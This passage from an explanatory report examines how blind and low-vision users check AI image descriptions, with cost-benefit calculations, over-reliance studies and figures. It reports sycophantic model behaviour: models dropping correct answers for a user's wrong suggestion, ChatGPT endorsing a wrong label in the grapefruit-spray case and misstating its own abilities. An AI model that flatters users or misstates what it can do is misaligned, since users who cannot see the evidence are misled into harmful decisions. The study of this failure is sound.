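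Two apps can also fail for the same reason if they are given the same photo. If blur has wiped out the small print, both have to guess at it, so a new photo from a different angle may help more than a new app. Users know that their photos can be at fault, and may be too ready to blame them. Adnin and Das report that every participant's first explanation for a wrong description was a poor image or something in it that was hard to make out. One participant suggested that the upload had flipped the picture of the man and his dog, which would have explained the swapped hands, but the picture had not been flipped.

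In the most convincing comparison in Alharbi's interviews, a participant checked Be My AI's answer by making a phone call. They had used the app to read the extension number on their work phone so they could give it to their family for emergencies. When they called the number to see if the phone would ring, they reached the school counselor's line instead. The call was a better check than a second app, which could also have misread a photo. An online search is a weaker test of the same kind. One participant looks up unfamiliar brand names they get from Seeing AI, but a search can only show that a brand exists, not that it is the one on the package.

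Some users also ask the assistant itself to confirm or reconsider its answer.

### Choosing tasks where mistakes show

People protect themselves from errors in large part by choosing what to ask. Alharbi's participants based this choice less on how often an app failed than on whether they would notice. They avoided visual tasks where errors were likely and hard to detect, such as finding something they had dropped or looking for stains on clothes. But they kept using the apps to read documents, even though they knew the text often contained errors, because they could usually spot and correct them.

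Tang's participants made similar choices. One man, an accessibility engineer, had an AI tool describe screenshots from clients. He knew each would have a pointer or highlight on some piece of code, so he knew roughly what a sensible answer would sound like. Another man used AI descriptions to choose photos to post online. He didn't mind if the app got the species of a tree wrong as long as he could tell scenery from people.

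This strategy is sound, but it rules out the tasks where an assistant is most useful, because the answers a user can't get any other way are also the hardest to check. Someone with an interview in an hour, for example, can't feel a coffee stain on a shirt. If nobody is around to look, an app that is usually right about stains is better than no information, even if the user can't detect its mistakes. Avoiding every such task would be under-reliance.

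### Why people skip checks

Adnin and Das identify four factors that decide whether people check an answer:

- **Context:** Participants were more likely to check answers for medical, financial, professional or public use than for personal use.
- **Stakes:** Even within one context, some errors matter more. When someone is cooking, a missed allergen is worse than a wrong heating time.
- **Verifiability:** This is how easily the user can check. A blind person may have to find a helper, and even copying text into another app can be slow with a screen reader.
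- **Believability:** People often skipped the check if nothing in the answer seemed "fishy."

These factors can conflict. Someone may check an answer they believe because the stakes are high, or leave a mild doubt unchecked because there is nobody to ask. One participant used Be My AI to write image descriptions for other blind people and had a sighted person check them before publication, because she didn't want to spread misinformation.

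Believability is the least reliable guide of the four. Stakes and verifiability are facts about the user's situation that users can judge fairly well, whereas believability is a guess about whether the answer is wrong, based largely on how the answer sounds. Be My AI's rich detail made its descriptions more convincing. Even participants who were skeptical of AI in general tended to trust them, partly because they valued not having to ask a sighted person. A confident tone is no better a sign of accuracy than rich detail. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, from sciencenews.dk, reports research in which AI systems often gave no sign of uncertainty when they were guessing.

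Tang and colleagues describe a more skeptical group. They call the habit of doubting AI tools, human helpers and the information itself "everyday uncertainty." Participants treated answers as provisional and looked for one that was good enough for the moment, given their purpose, the time available, the consequences of a mistake and the effort involved. People could also check an answer later. The paper's blind co-author used ChatGPT to learn the parts of a roof before a repair, then refined what he had learned several days later when he talked to the repair person.

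Adnin and Das found that people tended to play down both the likelihood and the seriousness of hallucinations. This seems to conflict with the other study, but someone can distrust AI in general and still accept most of its answers, and interviews capture the general attitude better than the individual decisions. Observation can also misrepresent everyday checking. None of Perera's 12 participants skipped checking, and all said they never fully trusted the output. However, they were doing tasks where accuracy was critical, in a session of about two hours, while researchers watched their screens. People are unlikely to be as thorough when reading a soup can at home.

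### How often do people check?

Nobody has published a good figure for how often blind and low-vision people ask sighted people to verify image descriptions. The best opportunity so far was a survey conducted between July and October 2025 by the American Foundation for the Blind, a US research and advocacy organization. It covered 1,735 American adults who used AI, including 368 who were blind or had low vision. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the overall results and notes that blind and low-vision participants did ask sighted people to verify descriptions, but it doesn't give a rate.

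In August, the foundation published a closer analysis, *AI and Its Use as Assistive Technology for People with Disabilities* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026). It covers the 622 respondents who used AI for visual descriptions, including 290 who were blind or had low vision. Of those 290, 51% used it at least once a day. Reading text was the most common use (93%), and 78% had it describe photos.

In the survey, 61 blind and low-vision users (21%) said a mistake in an AI description had hurt them or made their life harder, compared with about 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this is because blind users can't confirm a description by looking, and because they more often use descriptions for financial or medical information. The survey data can't separate the effects of these two factors. The 21% also excludes people who never found out about a mistake.

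In two of the cases, people caught the AI's error before it caused harm. One respondent used an AI tool to read and complete tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The tool gave information that would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the respondent avoided them by checking with a human. Another asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication, and the AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." This respondent caught the error without help because topical medication isn't chewed. They decided to stop using AI for such tasks and always confirm with a human. If the AI had said to apply the medication four times a day instead of twice, the answer would have sounded plausible.

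Silverman and colleagues also try to use people's accuracy ratings to infer how well they detect errors. Disabled respondents rated visual descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled respondents did, but rated AI captions as less accurate. The researchers take this to mean that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in visual descriptions. This could be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because more than a third of the disabled people who rated visual descriptions were sighted, and about 90% of those who rated captions could hear.

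### When is a check worth the trouble?

A simple calculation shows why people might reasonably skip many checks. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the user pays *c* and still suffers the loss from errors that slip through, which is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average. The check is therefore worthwhile when

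*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In the VisionPal study, 22% of answers were wrong. If a wrong answer would waste an hour, a check that catches half of all errors is worth up to 0.22 × 0.5 × 60 = 6.6 minutes of the user's time. At an error rate of 2%, closer to what the best models achieve on clear images, the same check is worth only 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. A user can shake a can in that time, but probably can't reach a volunteer and explain the problem.

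| Example | Error rate | Chance of catching an error | Loss if wrong | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant, wasted hour | 22% | 50% | 60 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Better assistant, wasted hour | 2% | 50% | 60 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Better assistant, wrong dose costs a day | 2% | 95% | 8 hours | 9.1 minutes |
| Shaking a can to tell peaches from pears | 22% | 0% | 60 minutes | 0 minutes |

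Apart from the 22%, these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Adnin and Das's factors fit into a single rule. Context and stakes determine the loss. Verifiability covers both how much effort a check takes and how likely it is to succeed. Believability is the user's estimate of the error rate. The ointment answer was easy to reject because the chance that it was wrong was close to 100% and noticing the problem took no effort.

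Asking a person to read a bank statement takes time and also means giving up some privacy. In the foundation's survey, 60% of blind and low-vision users of visual descriptions said they would rather have AI than a human read sensitive information, provided the tool didn't save or share the images. If it shared them with a tech company, only 16% preferred the AI. The more a user values privacy, the larger the loss a human check has to prevent to be worthwhile.

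The error rate is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on the photo, and the user may not know whether the photo they have just taken is clear. In tests by Garg and colleagues, GPT-4.1's error rate was 1.5% on clear photos and 31% on photos with several flaws. With the same one-hour loss and a check that catches half of errors, checking is worth about half a minute of the user's time for a clear photo and over nine minutes for one with several flaws.

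Experience can also mislead users. Someone who notices only half of an assistant's mistakes will estimate an error rate of 11% when it is really 22%, and will value a check at 3.3 minutes instead of 6.6. They will then check less and notice even fewer mistakes. Trying the app on familiar things helps correct this, because the user already knows the right answers and can count all the errors.

The basic rule also assumes that a check never casts doubt on a correct answer, but the clock and the hat show that it can. Suppose a second app wrongly disagrees with 5% of correct answers, and sorting out each disagreement takes ten minutes. At a 2% error rate, the user will face about five false alarms for every real error the check catches. The false alarms take an average of 0.49 minutes per check, which reduces the check's value from 0.6 minutes to about seven seconds. At a 22% error rate, they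 reduce its value only from 6.6 to 6.2 minutes. As assistants improve, a mediocre check can therefore take more time than it saves.

Not checking can be a reasonable choice, even when the answer turns out to be wrong, because checking everything would undo much of the benefit of having an assistant. A person who asks ten questions a day and spends five minutes checking each answer would lose 50 minutes a day.

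Skipping every check is harder to defend. At a 2% error rate, someone who asks one question a day and never checks will get about seven wrong answers a year. Most of these may be harmless, but under the rule, a five-minute call to the pharmacy about a dose is still worthwhile if it would almost certainly catch an error and a mistake would be worse than losing about four and a half hours.

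## Does asking the assistant to check its own answer help?

In the Maryland diary study, Be My AI told a man that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. That seemed far too much, so he asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" In a self-check request like this, the user asks the assistant to confirm, correct or reconsider its own answer. Other participants made similar requests, and some had the assistant redo its whole answer after they pointed out a mistake.

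Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues saw Be My AI give correct information after users challenged its answers, but they couldn't tell whether the model had gone back to the image or simply agreed with the user. Models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A user who can't see the image hears the same reply whether the model has checked again or just agreed.

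The man knew roughly what dog beds cost, so he noticed the error and supplied the right price himself. He couldn't know whether Be My AI would have agreed with him just as readily if the bed really had cost $699.90.

### Why a leading question is a weak test

A user learns something from a check only if its result depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the man was already 90% sure that the tag said $69.99. If the assistant accepts every correct suggestion and half of the wrong ones, a "yes" raises his confidence to about 95%. If it accepts every suggestion, a "yes" leaves his confidence at 90%.

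Models accept many wrong suggestions. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, gave five models 462 questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and math diagrams. They kept the questions each model answered correctly, then sent a second message asserting a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one.

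| Model | "The answer is X" | "I believe the correct answer is X" | "I am absolutely convinced the answer is X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68% | 37% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 58% | 48% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40% | 19% | 9% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 31% | 5% | 2% |

Flatly stating "The answer is X" did the most damage, more than insisting "I am absolutely convinced." Perhaps the models treated the first as information and the second as an opinion, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Results were worst on the pathology slides, which came with yes/no questions. This is a bad sign for questions like "Is there any mold on the cheese?", where the model has only one other answer to switch to when the user doubts it.

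These rates probably overstate the problem for someone reading a price tag with a current assistant, because the test included some hard images and newer models have replaced several of those tested. The researchers also didn't measure how often the models accepted a *correct* suggestion, which the user needs to know to interpret a "yes." *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) measures responses to correct and incorrect suggestions separately, as a correction rate and a sycophancy rate. Its user opinions were mildly worded, closer to the man's question, and they still changed more than 10% of answers in every model. The models changed their answers more often when the researchers lowered the image resolution. A blurred photo may therefore cause more errors and also make the model more likely to abandon a right answer.

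Models also vary widely in how much a user's claim changes their answers. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) added false statements about everyday scenes, such as the wrong color for a bathroom wall, to the user's message. On questions that the models could otherwise answer, Kimi-VL still answered correctly 64% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 37% of the time. Users have no easy way to find out which kind of model an app uses.

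A question can mislead without proposing an answer. "Is the chair to the left or right of the table?" assumes there is a chair. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks questions like this about objects that aren't in the picture. Qwen3-VL models scored 81% to 88% on the plain version and 58% on the harder main version. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorted false premises into 13 subtypes and also found that multimodal models struggled to recognize them.

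Developers can't fix this just by training models to stick to their answers. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in multimodal models, notes that methods for reducing sycophancy can make models reject valid corrections. A model like that would have kept telling the man that the dog bed cost $699.90.

### The grapefruit spray

Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, recorded what can happen when a blind user keeps challenging an answer. Six blind people and two with low vision tried the live video mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024. In two-hour sessions, with two researchers beside them, they worked through nine scenarios. Four involved objects, such as finding the chocolate bar with the most cocoa, and five involved places, such as locating an elevator.

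One task was to sort four spray bottles by brand and scent. A woman held up two of them, and ChatGPT correctly said that both were ruby grapefruit. She asked if it was sure that the scent wasn't peppermint citrus. ChatGPT replied that "if the label says peppermint citrus, then it's definitely that," but she needed ChatGPT to read the label for her.

She then asked what the label said, and ChatGPT answered peppermint citrus. She asked if it was sure, and it said yes. When she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it apologized for misspeaking. None of the four bottles was peppermint citrus. Her question about the label was good and neutral, but she asked it after the wrong scent had already come up.

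Another participant ran into a different problem when she asked about the ingredients of two seasonings. The sides facing the camera didn't list them, so ChatGPT told her what such seasonings usually contain. She asked it to check the label. It agreed, gave nearly the same list again and asked whether she could read the ingredients off the label herself. Checking the same view again couldn't have helped, so ChatGPT should have asked her to turn the bottles.

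ChatGPT often responded as if participants could see. It asked people whether they noticed any signs or landmarks, and six of the eight found questions like these confusing or frustrating. Several told it they were blind, but it mostly kept giving advice for sighted users. It told one woman, who has some sight in one eye, "You might have to check a sign or ask someone nearby." She said a blind person might feel dismissed by this.

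Asking someone is still a good check, but a sign is no help to a person who can't read it.

Asking ChatGPT about its own abilities didn't work well either. Six participants asked whether it could describe things continuously as the camera moved, and it wrongly answered that it could. One then panned the camera around the room and heard nothing.

Chang and colleagues didn't count how often ChatGPT accepted a wrong suggestion, and the product they studied is now two years old. The grapefruit exchange is a single case, but Islam and colleagues found the same behavior in several models from 2026.

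### Asking neutrally and starting a new chat

A neutral question leaves out the user's guess. The man with the dog bed could have said, "Read me the price on the tag, one digit at a time." If Be My AI had answered $69.99 without being given that number, he would have had much better evidence for it, because a model is unlikely to produce the exact price he suspected by chance.

Asking the assistant to check its answer helps only if the model looks at the picture again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this by secretly swapping images. After a model had reasoned about one picture, the researchers replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different right answer, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. The largest model tested, a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length before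 answering, got 88.8% of the questions right when it saw only the second picture. After the swap, it carried on from its earlier reasoning despite the added sentence, and got 34.1% right.

The models did much better when the request to look again came as a new message from the user. The same model then scored 85.4%, and a much smaller one recovered from 36.6% to 67.5%. A neutral request from the user can therefore make a model use the image again, while the model's own remark about checking does not. The study tested only open models because its method doesn't work on closed ones such as ChatGPT.

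In the swap experiment, though, the second picture contained clear evidence that the first answer was wrong. Asking again about the same blurred label gives the model no new information. One Maryland participant asks about blacks, grays and navies a couple of times and trusts the color if the answer stays the same. Her method would catch few of a current model's mistakes, given the consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured.

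Models don't gain much from revising their answers on text tasks either. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after it revised its own answers, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 96.8% to 96.4%.

An earlier answer can also influence the check. Lyu and colleagues planted one false sentence about the picture at the start of a model's reasoning, where it looked like the model's own observation. The ten models recovered from the false sentence only 50% of the time on average, on questions about everyday scenes that they could answer unaided. When the researchers replaced the picture with a written description, the models recovered 86% of the time. Most of these questions were about colors, and a wrong color rarely sounds implausible.

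Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence improved every model's results on these scenes by 2 to 15 percentage points. But it also led models to treat true information as doubtful. On questions about charts, one model dropped 22% of its right answers after the same cue.

A new chat removes the old answer. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same swapped pictures to measure how much this might help. Five Qwen models repeated the outdated answer 39% of the time when they had access to their earlier reasoning. Blocking that access cut the rate to 4%. Correct answers rose only from 35% to 54%, so many of the new answers were wrong in some other way.

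Fan and colleagues found no reliable gain from an instruction alone. This seems to conflict with Shi, Yang and colleagues, who saw a recovery after a user's message. The two teams used different models and put the instruction in different places, and either could explain why their results differ. Users who start a new chat don't have to rely on the instruction.

Starting a new chat after a correction may also be safer than continuing the old one. Across 16 models, those that had switched from a wrong answer to the right one went back to the wrong answer about 10% of the time when the exchange continued, compared with about 1% for models that had never given the wrong answer. However, starting a new chat means the user has to send the photo and explain the situation again.

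### A new photo or a different model

A new photo can fix errors that rewording the question can't, because it may show what the first one missed. In the Maryland study, some requests failed because the text was missing from the photo or unreadable, and sending more photos resolved 66% of these cases. But one woman photographed a bottle from many angles and distances, and asked Be My AI how to improve the picture, and never got a clear one. Be My AI usually gave generic advice, such as to hold the camera steady, when the problem was that the object was partly out of the frame.

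Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, compared a closer view with repeated attempts, using screenshots rather than photos. Models had to click on the item described in an instruction. A second look at an enlarged part of the screen cut misses by 65% for Gemini 3.8 and 41% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but made no clear difference for GPT-6.1. Repeating the click three times and taking a vote gained at most 13%. For a blind user, the nearest equivalent to the enlarged view is a photo taken closer to the label.

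In the same experiments, checking with a different model exposed more errors than checking with the same one. A second attempt by the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. When a different model made the second attempt, the two gave the same wrong answer in 29% to 48% of cases. A cheaper second model caught 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, while GPT-6.1 caught only 17% of its own. The cheaper model also raised more alarms.

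Finding an error is easier than fixing it. A plain vote among three models still missed 12.3% of targets, while GPT-6.1 using the enlarged view missed 13.7%.

Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both gotten wrong. On one set of questions, the two picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, so this problem may grow as assistants improve. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained multimodal models all gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the picture.

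| Check | What changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question ("Does it say $69.99?") | The model hears the user's guess | It may simply agree |
| Neutral question in the same chat | The model gets a prompt to look again | Its old answer is still in view |
| New chat, same photo | The old answer is gone | It may misread the photo the same way |
| New photo | The evidence is new | The detail may still be blurred or out of view |
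| Different model | The system reading the photo is different | Models share some errors |

Users can combine these. A new photo in a different app, with a neutral question, changes everything except the object itself.

### How much is agreement worth?

VisionPal has a 22% error rate. Suppose an assistant has the same error rate and all its other answers are correct, so it is right 78% of the time. If a user gets a second answer that matches the first, how confident should they be that it is correct?

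In the best case, the second answer is also right 78% of the time and its errors are independent of the first one's. We also assume that two wrong answers match only one time in ten, since there are many ways to misread a label.

- Both answers are right in 0.78 × 0.78 = 60.8% of cases.
- Both are wrong and match in 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.5% of cases.

The answers therefore match in 61.3% of cases. They match and are right in 60.8% of cases, so a matching answer has a 99% chance of being right (60.8 / 61.3).

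Suppose the user asks the same assistant about the same photo again, and that it repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time.

- It repeats a right answer in 0.78 × 0.95 = 74.1% of cases.
- It repeats a wrong answer in 0.22 × 0.80 = 17.6% of cases.

Agreement now raises the user's confidence only to 81% (74.1 / 91.7), three percentage points higher than before they asked. The second answer matches the first far more often than in the best case, so it sounds more reassuring even though a match is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

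The 80% is an assumption, but it falls within the range that Shi, Gan and Jiang measured for repeated attempts by the same model. The next table uses their figures for repeated errors and still assumes that second answers repeat 95% of correct first answers. The 95% is generous for a different model, especially a weaker one.

| Second answer | Repeats a right answer | Repeats a wrong answer | Confidence after agreement |
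|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 78% | 2% | 99% |
| Different model | 95% | 29–48% | 88–92% |
| Same model again | 95% | 64–83% | 80–84% |
| Assistant that always agrees | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The ratio between the two middle columns measures how informative a repeated answer is. If an assistant is as likely to repeat a wrong answer as a right one, repeating the answer gives the user no further evidence that it is right, however accurate the assistant is.

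Disagreement between the two answers can be more useful than agreement. In the 81% example, the answers differ only 8% of the time, but when they do, the chance that the first was right drops from 78% to 47%. That is a good reason to check some other way, although asking again exposes only one error in five.

With a more accurate assistant, most disagreements are again false alarms. If the first answer is right 97% of the time and the repeat rates stay the same, the first answer is right in 89% of the cases where the second differs.

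## How many errors do users miss, and when is that over-reliance?

In the clearest test so far, blind and low-vision people accepted about half of an app's wrong answers and rejected about 4% of its right ones. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, gave 12 people an object-recognition app to use at home. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light and four were legally blind. Each received 15 grocery products, some easy to confuse, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or apricot and mango cans of the same sparkling water.

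Participants first heard the list of products. They then picked one up at random, photographed it, listened to the app's label, and said whether the label was right and how sure they were. Each person went through the products twice, for 30 labels in total. When its confidence score was too low, the app said "Don't know" and the participant took another photo, which happened 216 times. The test therefore excluded wrong labels with confidence scores below the cutoff.

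### Counting both kinds of mistake

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it. Hong and Kacorri report the average number of each outcome per person. Multiplying by 12 gives the totals:

| | User accepted it | User rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Right label (272) | 262 | 10 |
| Wrong label (88) | 44 | 38 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that users accept, which was 44 of 88 (50%). The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject, which was 10 of 272 (about 4%). Six wrong labels are missing from the published averages, so the over-reliance rate could be as high as 57%.

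The rate at which users accept wrong answers and the rate at which they reject right ones mean little without each other. A user could avoid rejecting any right answers by believing everything, or avoid accepting any wrong ones by believing nothing, though in the second case the app would be of no use to them.

The name "over-reliance rate" is also slightly harsh, because the rate counts every wrong answer a user accepts, including ones nobody could reasonably have doubted. Accepting those isn't really over-reliance, so the rate is an upper limit on over-reliance.

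The 50% figure is rough because the study had 12 participants and they differed widely. On average they caught 49% of the errors they encountered, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Their judgment was still useful. Of the labels they heard, 24% were wrong, compared with 14% of those they accepted. About four in five of the labels they rejected were wrong.

Their confidence was a much weaker guide to whether a label was right. They were certain or very certain of 90% of the right labels they accepted, but also of 84% of the wrong ones. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. The second time through the products, participants judged each label in about four seconds instead of seven but caught no more errors.

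Hong and Kacorri attribute the low detection rate to products that feel alike. One participant easily noticed when the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth is more liquid, but there was no such clue with cans of the same shape and weight. Another participant caught a mistake only because the app identified both cans of sparkling water as apricot.

If that is right, more suspicion alone wouldn't have helped much. Suppose participants had also rejected some of the labels they accepted, choosing at random because the cans felt the same. They would have rejected about six correct labels for every extra error they caught (262 to 44). That isn't worth it for soft drinks, but it could be for pills if rejecting a label means calling a pharmacist.

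### Why trust ratings can't give these rates

Most studies ask people how much they trust an assistant, which is easier than counting the answers they accept. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. A user who spots every error might still rate it as trustworthy because most of its answers are right, and a user who spots none might give it the same rating because all of its answers seem right.

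Trust ratings also reflect things other than accuracy. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. People who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of trusting its results highly, compared with people who didn't consider it useful. Being very familiar with it only about doubled the odds. People may find AI useful because they trust it, or trust it because they find it useful, but in either case a high trust rating is a poor measure of whether they notice mistakes.

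People can also use a tool that they distrust. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) titled their focus-group study of 20 disabled people *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*. A review table in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats skepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. A person can doubt an answer and still act on it without checking it.

This gap between attitude and behavior also appeared in 2017, with much older captioning models. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues observed six blind Twitter users reading 14 tweets with computer-generated image captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that this could happen and explained the confidence estimates in the captions.

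One of the tweets was from Hillary Clinton and rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us." Its photo showed her walking onto a stage. The caption opened with a statement of low confidence, then described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant had said that she trusted captions only about 50% and had her daughter look at photos before she shared them. Yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one "thinking it was a photo of a skateboarder." She reconciled the caption with the tweet by imagining an older man on the skateboard.

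Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, one with his arm around the other, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay. Another said the racquet might really be a badminton paddle or a beach ball.

These people noticed that the caption and the tweet didn't fit together, but they invented a story to connect them instead of doubting the caption. A user who does this can miss an error even after hearing a clue to it.

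MacLeod and colleagues followed this with an online experiment in which 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users each read ten captioned tweets. Their overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5. Their trust in individual captions, rated on a three-point scale, averaged 2.0 when the caption fit the tweet and 1.9 when it didn't, although all four mismatched captions were at least partly wrong.

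The wording of the confidence estimate also affected trust in ill-fitting captions, which averaged 1.8 when it stressed the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong") and 2.0 when it stressed the chance of being right. These differences are statistically detectable but small. The experiment can't provide an over-reliance rate, because participants never had to accept or reject a caption.

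A caption can fit its context and still be wrong. One caption described a bear in the water, which suited the tweet about wildlife photography, but the photo showed two otters. The system's probability estimates could also mislead users, as when it gave a 98% chance that an alligator on a golf course was a horse.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with multimodal models. In the study, 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. The answers came from GPT-4V, an early version of Gemini, and people experienced in describing images.

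Blind and low-vision raters judged how likely each answer was to be correct, and their ratings averaged 0.84 out of 1 for all three sources. Sighted raters who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others. Gemini also scored lower than GPT-4V, 0.45 to 0.76, in an automatic comparison with the human experts' answers.

Worryingly, the ratings were just as high for the least accurate source. The high average alone isn't a sign of over-reliance, since many of the answers were right. In interviews, blind and low-vision raters said that details made an answer more convincing and that expressions of uncertainty made it less so. GPT-4V's answers were detailed but often included a note that the photo was unclear, while Gemini's were short and seldom did. Only 14% of Gemini's responses to unanswerable questions stated that it couldn't answer, compared with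 82% of GPT-4V's, so Gemini's answers seemed trustworthy partly because they left out warnings that the raters needed.

The raters judged answers about other people's photos, so they couldn't feel the object, take another picture or ask anyone nearby. The study therefore measures how well people can judge an answer from its wording, which is only one of the ways they check in daily life.

VisionPal's ratings may also partly reflect how easily users could notice errors. Participants gave one of the top two trust ratings in more than 87% of the uses where they wanted to understand a scene. When they wanted to locate an object, they were dissatisfied in 20% of uses, among the highest rates for any goal. The app often got positions wrong, but people can also check a position by reaching for the object, whereas a description of a distant view is hard to disprove. This evidence is only suggestive,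 because both goals were uncommon and one rating measured trust while the other measured satisfaction.

### Checking and still missing errors

People can miss errors even when they check the AI's work. In the spreadsheet study by Perera and colleagues, all 12 participants checked it, but they missed about half of the visual errors.

Eleven of the participants were totally blind and one was legally blind. Each used their own screen reader and preferred AI tool, most often ChatGPT, either to analyze ten years of World Bank inflation data for 162 countries and make a chart, or to add formulas and color formatting to a marksheet for 100 students. The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them visual. Charts were missing or cut off, data points were wrong, legends appeared twice, and cells had the wrong color or none.

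Half of 15 is only seven or eight errors, too few for a firm rate. The tasks also differ from asking about a photo, because participants were judging something the AI had made. Still, the results resemble those of the grocery test, in that participants were much worse at catching errors when their own tools gave them no access to the evidence. With a screen reader, they could inspect a formula or sort a column and compare the results, but they couldn't directly perceive that the edge of a chart was missing.

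All but one participant said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work. In a real job, that person would presumably have caught some of the missed errors.

Participants also tended to put more trust in tools that were accessible and had a good reputation, and one acknowledged agreeing with the output even when the data was wrong. This is harder to excuse, because accessibility is a good reason to choose a tool but doesn't make its charts accurate.

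People who can examine the original material also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Judging a lesson is more subjective than naming a drink, so these results don't show that blind users are better at spotting errors than the experts. But they make it hard to treat a 50% miss rate as a sign of unusual gullibility.

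Hong and Kacorri also cite an earlier study of speech recognition, in which users without visual cues missed more than half of the transcription errors. Here too, how many errors people miss seems to depend heavily on the evidence available to them.

### The case that users over-rely

Much of the evidence for over-reliance comes from VisionPal, whose users reported high trust in it even though it often made errors, many of them wrong numbers that sounded plausible. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also describe a participant with low vision who gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers after it had repeatedly been accurate.

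The interviews before the grocery test suggest the same thing. The 12 participants described their habits with eight camera apps, most often Seeing AI, for a total of 20 person-app pairs. In nine pairs, the person never verified the results. In six, the person reported never encountering an error, which may mean that they hadn't noticed any. One participant said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it." Another said that if the app was wrong, she wouldn't know.

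In 16 of the 20 combinations, people agreed that they cared about recognition errors, especially in bills, banknotes and expiration dates.

"Never verify" covers at least two habits, though. Many participants said they trusted the app, but others said they saw no need for a separate check because errors were easy to detect. One woman who never verified what Seeing AI read to her said that its mistakes tend to follow patterns and that she can work out the correct numbers. That is a form of checking, but it may work less well than she thinks, since most participants in the grocery test found errors easy to identify and still missed half of them.

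Huh and colleagues go further, writing that blind people "consume model answers without further verification." This is wrong as a general claim, because users have described many ways of checking answers.

### What users can say in reply

The most common reply to concerns about over-reliance is that users are already skeptical. Participants in *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study, said that AI can hallucinate and that they use their own judgment before relying on it for work. One participant caught a measurement error because they knew the subject, though the system gave no warning.

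Skepticism alone is a weak defense, because it prevents harm only if it leads users to check a wrong answer or decide differently. The woman who would have retweeted the skateboarder was skeptical too, and she had a sensible rule about asking her daughter.

A better reply is that without the captions, users may have no information at all. One of MacLeod's participants was alarmed to learn how wrong the captions could be, but he still preferred more information that might be wrong to less that was reliable, because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. This preference seems right for a stranger's holiday photo, where an occasional mistake does little harm.

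The argument fails when a wrong answer replaces a better source. Someone who doesn't know the dose on a medicine bottle will probably ask a pharmacist, but may not if the assistant misreads the label and says "100 milligrams" in a confident voice. They are then worse off than they would have been without the assistant, even if it reads most labels correctly.

Checking is also more work without sight. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes blind people trying out AI instructions for their computers. They carried out each step, listened to the screen reader and often went back to make sure nothing had broken, so a task that takes a sighted person seconds could take minutes. One participant repeated the wrong steps two or three times, thinking they had missed something. Repeating the steps was also how the participant found out that the answer was wrong, though it is easy to call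 it over-reliance in hindsight.

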